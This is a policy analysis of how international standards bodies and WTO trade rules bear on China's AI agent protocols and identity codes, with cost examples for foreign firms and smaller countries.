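An ISO or ITU standard is voluntary, but the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives it legal weight. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a compulsory product rule must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is about to be completed. The government may depart from the standard only if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Under Article 2.5, a rule that serves such an aim and follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that challenges it must prove otherwise.

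Peru used Article 2.4 against the EU in a case that ended in 2002. The EU let only one species, found mainly in European waters, carry the name "sardines". An international food standard also allowed the name for related species, such as the one Peru exported, if the label said which kind they were. The WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU should have based its rule on that standard.

Suppose ISO adopts an agent identity standard modelled on the Chinese code. China could then make its code compulsory with less fear of a trade dispute, while a country that wanted a different compulsory design would have to justify it. If ISO chose another design, China would have to justify making its own code compulsory under the same article. A government therefore has a reason to care about the text of an international standard even if it expects few companies to follow it voluntarily.

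The agreement doesn't list international standards bodies, but it requires them to be open to all WTO members. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that a group behind a "dolphin-safe" tuna label didn't qualify because countries could join only by invitation. ISO and the ITU easily meet this requirement. The IETF's position is less clear, since anyone can take part but countries can't be members.

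The agreement also applies only to goods, while many agents are online services. The WTO's services agreement has a weaker duty to take international standards into account. Enforcement is weak too, because the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can often block a ruling by appealing.

### China's agent texts at the ITU

Chinese organisations have been quick to bring work on agent standards to the ITU. ITU's *AI Agents* lists seven texts on subjects from agent platforms to customer service. It dates them all 2025, although some were still drafts at the end of that year.

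One standard that did pass, F.748.46, covers how to evaluate an agent's perception, memory, planning and other skills. The study group consented to it on 24 January 2025, and it became a Recommendation only 51 days later, on 16 March, according to ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025). ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2024) lists China's industry ministry (MIIT), China Telecom and a research institute in Nanjing as the standard's three supporters.

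The ITU draft closest to the Chinese national series covers agent interoperability. CAICT, an institute under MIIT, and the same Nanjing institute proposed it in September 2025 (ITU's *Proposed new work item on Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025)). By November, its listed supporters were Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE, and its target date was December 2027, according to ITU's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025). By August 2026, it had a Recommendation number, F.748.93, and a new title that began "Framework and Requirements" (ITU (2026)). The number means the draft has advanced, but it doesn't prove that members have approved it.

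Even if they do, this wouldn't make AIP an international protocol. The ITU describes a text in which agents cooperate through common "task" and "message" objects, which are also basic units of A2A. A text general enough to fit both protocols would be easier to approve but less useful to the companies that wrote AIP.

Chinese organisations have other proposals in progress at the ITU. MIIT, Alibaba, China's three big telecom operators and others support a draft on agent platforms (ITU's *Framework and requirements for AI agents platform* (2025)). In a different study group, CAICT and two operators proposed ITU's *Requirements and framework for AI-agent interconnection in future network* (2025). In June 2026 China Mobile and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed a text on how agents communicate over mobile networks (ITU's *Requirements and framework of AI-agent communication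 in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* (2026)). Researchers at the university also wrote the public design closest to AIP.

A few proposals have foreign partners. Japan's national communications research institute co-signed ITU's *Roadmap to standardization on AI Agent interconnection* (2025), and a South Korean university joined CAICT and China Telecom in proposing ITU's *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* (2026). Agreeing on a roadmap or a glossary is useful, but it doesn't commit anyone to a Chinese protocol.

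Identity is the most open subject, and China is not the only leader on it. In July 2026 the ITU announced a focus group on how people and agents can identify one another and how agents can remain accountable. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026) says the group will draw up terms, designs, security benchmarks and a roadmap for possible standards. According to ITU, the group's chair comes from the French company Thales and a vice-chair from Huawei. Focus groups can't issue standards, but their reports often shape later work by study groups.

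### What the 29 standards cover

China is more active still in ISO and IEC. On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, a deputy director at the State Administration for Market Regulation, told a press conference that China was leading the drafting of 78 international AI standards in the two bodies. *China Leads the Drafting of 78 International AI Standards* (Wang Yueyang, 2026) quotes Sun as dividing them into 29 general standards and 49 for particular industries. The general standards concentrate on data governance, human-machine interaction, and safety and trustworthiness. None of the published accounts of the press conference mentions an agent standard among the 78, so the figure is not evidence that AIP is spreading.

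China has published 15 of its national AI standards in foreign languages, including English, Khmer and Lao, and plans to translate another 78 into 12 languages. The planned translations include standards on agents, according to National Business Daily. One stated purpose of the translations is to make certification cheaper for Chinese companies that export computing power and large models.

China began promoting the agent series itself earlier. *China pushes AI agent interoperability and space computing at WAIC 2026* (Chen, 2026) reported that China used the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July to launch initiatives on agent collaboration and computing in space. The English translation of the series was also released there, and CCTV News called the series the first systematic set of its kind in the world. A translation lets foreign engineers read the standard and find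 its faults, but they still need a reason to implement it.

The 49 sector standards are at different stages. Economic Daily reports that two standards on managing water systems have come out, as has the first part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need repair. Work has only formally started on a guide to smart warehouses and a standard on AI in running cities, which involves experts from 16 countries. It is fair to say that China "leads" all 49, but readers could easily mistake the total for a count of finished standards.

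### Proposals, posts and use

China seems to have comfortably passed the target in its 2024 guidelines of helping to draft more than 20 international AI standards. The guidelines also set a harder target of getting more than 1,000 companies to adopt and promote the new standards (Shenzhen Daily, *China to set 50 new standards*, 2024). Most of the figures officials gave in November 2026 count work inside committees rather than adoption by companies.

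| Measure | Chinese example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Agent interconnection at the ITU | Whether other members accept or rewrite them |
| Projects led | 29 general and 49 sector standards | How many are finished |
| Experts | Nearly 400 in the AI bodies of ISO and IEC | Whether they persuade anyone |
| Posts | Two of about five working-group convenors | How much a convenor can decide |
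| Approved texts | F.748.46 | Whether anyone outside China uses it |
| Foreign use | A data-quality standard in the EU | Who uses it, and for what |

The figures for experts and posts come from ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026), which reports that China holds two of the convenor posts in the main AI committee, or 40%. A convenor organizes a group's work and decides when its members have agreed, which gives the convenor some influence over a close argument. But convenors are supposed to act neutrally, and a large delegation could also mean that China sends people to every group, including those where little happens.

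Approved texts are weak evidence too, as the ITU's work shows. More than 300 people from 65 countries attended a summit in Seoul in December 2025 where the three big standards organisations promised to cooperate on AI (ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025)). The drafting meetings are much smaller. At one, 55 participants from nine of the ITU's 194 member countries consented to eight drafts, which opened a four-week comment period (ITU's *Executive summary* (2026)). The drafts may have been good, but their approval would show only that the other 185 countries didn't object.

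Sometimes an international standard exists for years without much use abroad. ISO and IEC added SM2, a Chinese method for digital signatures, to one of their standards in 2018. Most software outside China still uses other methods, and the major browsers don't accept SM2 website certificates.

The best Chinese example is in the last row of the table. It concerns ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard on managing data quality whose development China led. Fan Kefeng, of the institute that led the drafting of AIP, said that EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for judging whether AI systems comply with the rules (Fu Lili). That would be influence, because a European company might change its procedures as a result. However, Fan didn't name the bodies, and a technical reference is much weaker than a harmonised standard. Chinese leadership also doesn't make the content especially Chinese,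 because experts from many countries edit an ISO text, and another leader might have produced much the same document.

Better measures for AIP would be the number of foreign products that support it, the number of foreign tenders that specify it, and the share of jobs between companies abroad that run over it. Officials haven't published any of these figures.

### New IP

Huawei's New IP shows that a Chinese proposal can stall at the ITU even with a well-prepared campaign. In 2018 the ITU set up a focus group on the networks of 2030, chaired by an engineer from Huawei's American research arm. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and MIIT asked the ITU to start designing new internet protocols. They argued that existing protocols couldn't guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery and holograms, coped poorly with a mix of satellite and ground networks, and lacked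 built-in security.

The IETF replied in March 2020 that it had seen no evidence that the existing protocols couldn't evolve to meet these needs. It was already working on guaranteed delivery times, for example. It also warned that a second, overlapping set of protocols could stop networks from working together. Western governments and civil society groups feared that a redesign at the ITU, where states hold the votes, would make it easier for governments to watch users or cut them off. Huawei said New IP was a purely technical project, but its supporters never got the ITU to agree to go ahead with it.

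AIP is better placed than New IP in some ways. It has a published text and working code, it addresses a real gap in agent identity, and it faces no incumbent as entrenched as the internet protocols. But the IETF's reply to New IP, that existing protocols can evolve, also applies to the parts of the series on messages and tool calls, because MCP and A2A can evolve too. The political objection applies more strongly to an identity code than it did to New IP, because a registration service that can suspend an agent's credentials is openly designed to cut agents off.

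Huawei's engineers had more success with smaller changes. They worked with engineers from Cisco and elsewhere on extensions to IPv6 and took some of them through the IETF's standards process. China's government now promotes a family of such extensions as "IPv6+", and ChinaTechNews reports that a November 2026 plan for the country's networks includes it. The equivalent for agents would be an extension to A2A that carried the Chinese identity code, which foreign developers would find much easier to accept than a new protocol.

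### Exports, free software and recognition

A standard can spread without an international vote. Suppose a Chinese contractor builds a port's booking system for $50 million and includes AIP at no extra charge. Adding A2A would cost another $200,000, and the port's director declines because they see no benefit in it this year. If 40 trucking companies already use A2A and each then pays $20,000 for an adapter, the port's $200,000 saving costs them $800,000 in total. The director's choice made sense for the port, but the country would have been better off paying for both.

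Open-source software gives the importing country more control. The port's programmers can change an open-source version of AIP to accept identity codes from their own government's registry. China would then have exported a message format without the power to suspend the port's agents.

Governments can make a standard cheaper to meet by recognising each other's tests. A company selling an agent in five countries would pay $150,000 if each required its own $30,000 test, but only $30,000 if all five accepted one test. Economic Daily reports that China has started joint projects on AI standards with Laos and Cambodia in fields such as farming, health care and transport. China has also signed a memorandum on standards with Russia and set up regular channels with ASEAN and the EU. China Daily's *APEC eyes need for standards to cover AI* (2026) reports that officials from Asia-Pacific economies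 discussed harmonising AI standards in Dalian in August 2026.

None of these arrangements is known to require a government to accept Chinese agent certificates. A memorandum usually commits the parties only to further talks. Full mutual recognition, in which each government trusts the other's laboratories enough to admit products based on their test results, normally takes years to negotiate. Laos and Cambodia are still worth watching because a country with few AI standards of its own gives up less by adopting another country's.

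### The cost of separate protocols

If China uses AIP and most other countries use MCP and A2A, companies that trade between China and those countries have to work with both sets of protocols. Suppose 5,000 foreign companies each spend $30,000 to support AIP and $10,000 a year to maintain it. Together they would spend $150 million at the start and $50 million a year. If they instead shared five gateway services that translate between the protocols, each costing $4 million a year, the total would be $20 million a year. Either amount is tiny compared with China's foreign trade in goods, which is worth more than $6 trillion a year. AI systems that write adapters could reduce the cost further.

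Translation errors could cost more than the gateway software. If a gateway translates 99.9% of messages correctly and an order takes 20 messages, about 2% of orders will contain an error (1 − 0.999^20). Most of these errors would be harmless, and a final confirmation that both sides check would catch many of the rest. With decent testing, gateways are probably good enough for translating messages.

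Gateways aren't good enough for verifying identity, because rewriting an order breaks its signature. Separate registries could also let a fraudster whose agent loses its credentials in China register it abroad and come back through a gateway, unless the registries share their lists of suspended agents.

A better arrangement might resemble the passport system, in which each country issues its own passports in a common format set by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The chip in a modern passport carries the issuing country's digital signature, which border officers elsewhere can check with that country's public key. The system works without a world registry of travellers, and a country can still refuse entry to someone with a valid passport. Agent registries could work the same way if governments agreed on a format for credentials and on how to exchange keys and lists of suspensions. The hard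 part would be trust, because American and Chinese banks would each want to know how carefully the other country's registration services check who owns an agent.

This would also require less agreement than a common protocol, since China could keep using AIP at home and companies elsewhere could keep using A2A.

### What a mandatory code would ask of foreign companies

Without such an arrangement, a compulsory identity code would directly affect foreign companies' access to the Chinese market, as SESEC warns. How much they would have to do to comply depends on rules that China hasn't written yet.

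A German valve maker might run a sales agent on a server in Stuttgart that quotes prices to a pump maker in Ningbo. The company would first need to know whether its agent "operates in China". If it does, the company would have to prove its identity to a Chinese registration service, perhaps with translated and notarised documents or through a local representative. It would then have to describe the agent, protect the agent's key, keep the entry up to date and find out what to do if someone suspends it. If the credentials had to use Chinese signature methods such as SM2, the company's software would have to support them.

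Most of these costs don't grow with sales. If they come to €20,000 a year, they equal 10% of sales for a company selling €200,000 of valves to China, but 0.1% for one selling €20 million. The smaller company might go back to quoting prices by email.

A large company may worry more about suspension. If all its Chinese customers check the same registry, an official could block its agents from dealing with all of them at once, for example during a trade dispute. China could reduce that fear by publishing the grounds for suspension and offering an appeal. If the code counts as a product rule with a significant effect on trade, WTO rules would also give other governments a chance to comment on it in advance.

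A narrower rule that covered only consequential actions, such as large payments, would serve China's stated purposes nearly as well, and it could accept foreign credentials that meet the same tests. Chinese exporters would benefit too, since other governments could copy whatever China demands. If the EU and the United States each required their own code on the same terms, the pump maker would need three codes.

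### What smaller countries can do

Most countries won't write an agent protocol. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America often have to adopt AI systems designed for very different conditions. Critics cited in the paper think countries that copy European rules may lack the means to enforce them, and a country that copies a Chinese registry could have the same problem. By July 2025, only about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy.

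The easiest choice is to take a complete package from one supplier, which gets the port working soon but leaves someone abroad in charge of the registry. A country can protect itself cheaply when it signs the contract by requiring the supplier to support at least two protocols, hand over the records in a usable form if the contract ends, and let the country decide whose identity codes to accept. It is much easier to ask for the $200,000 A2A connection before the port is built than afterwards.

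Having its own registry would give a country more independence, but it is expensive for a small one. If a registry costs $5 million a year and the country has 1,000 registered agents, the cost is $5,000 per agent. If ten countries with 10,000 agents between them shared the registry, the cost would be about $500 per agent. ASEAN and the African Union, which already has a common AI strategy, are obvious groups to try this. Countries with few agents could also reasonably wait. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that about 37% of people in Africa use the internet, and officials there may have better uses for the money.

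Smaller countries have more power in the ITU than they use. African states alone hold more than a quarter of the votes, but a draft on the fast approval route never comes to a vote unless someone objects. Keeping one good engineer in the agent meetings might cost $150,000 a year, or $15,000 each if ten countries shared the cost. That engineer could read each draft, check whether it assumes a central registry, and file any objection within the four weeks allowed.
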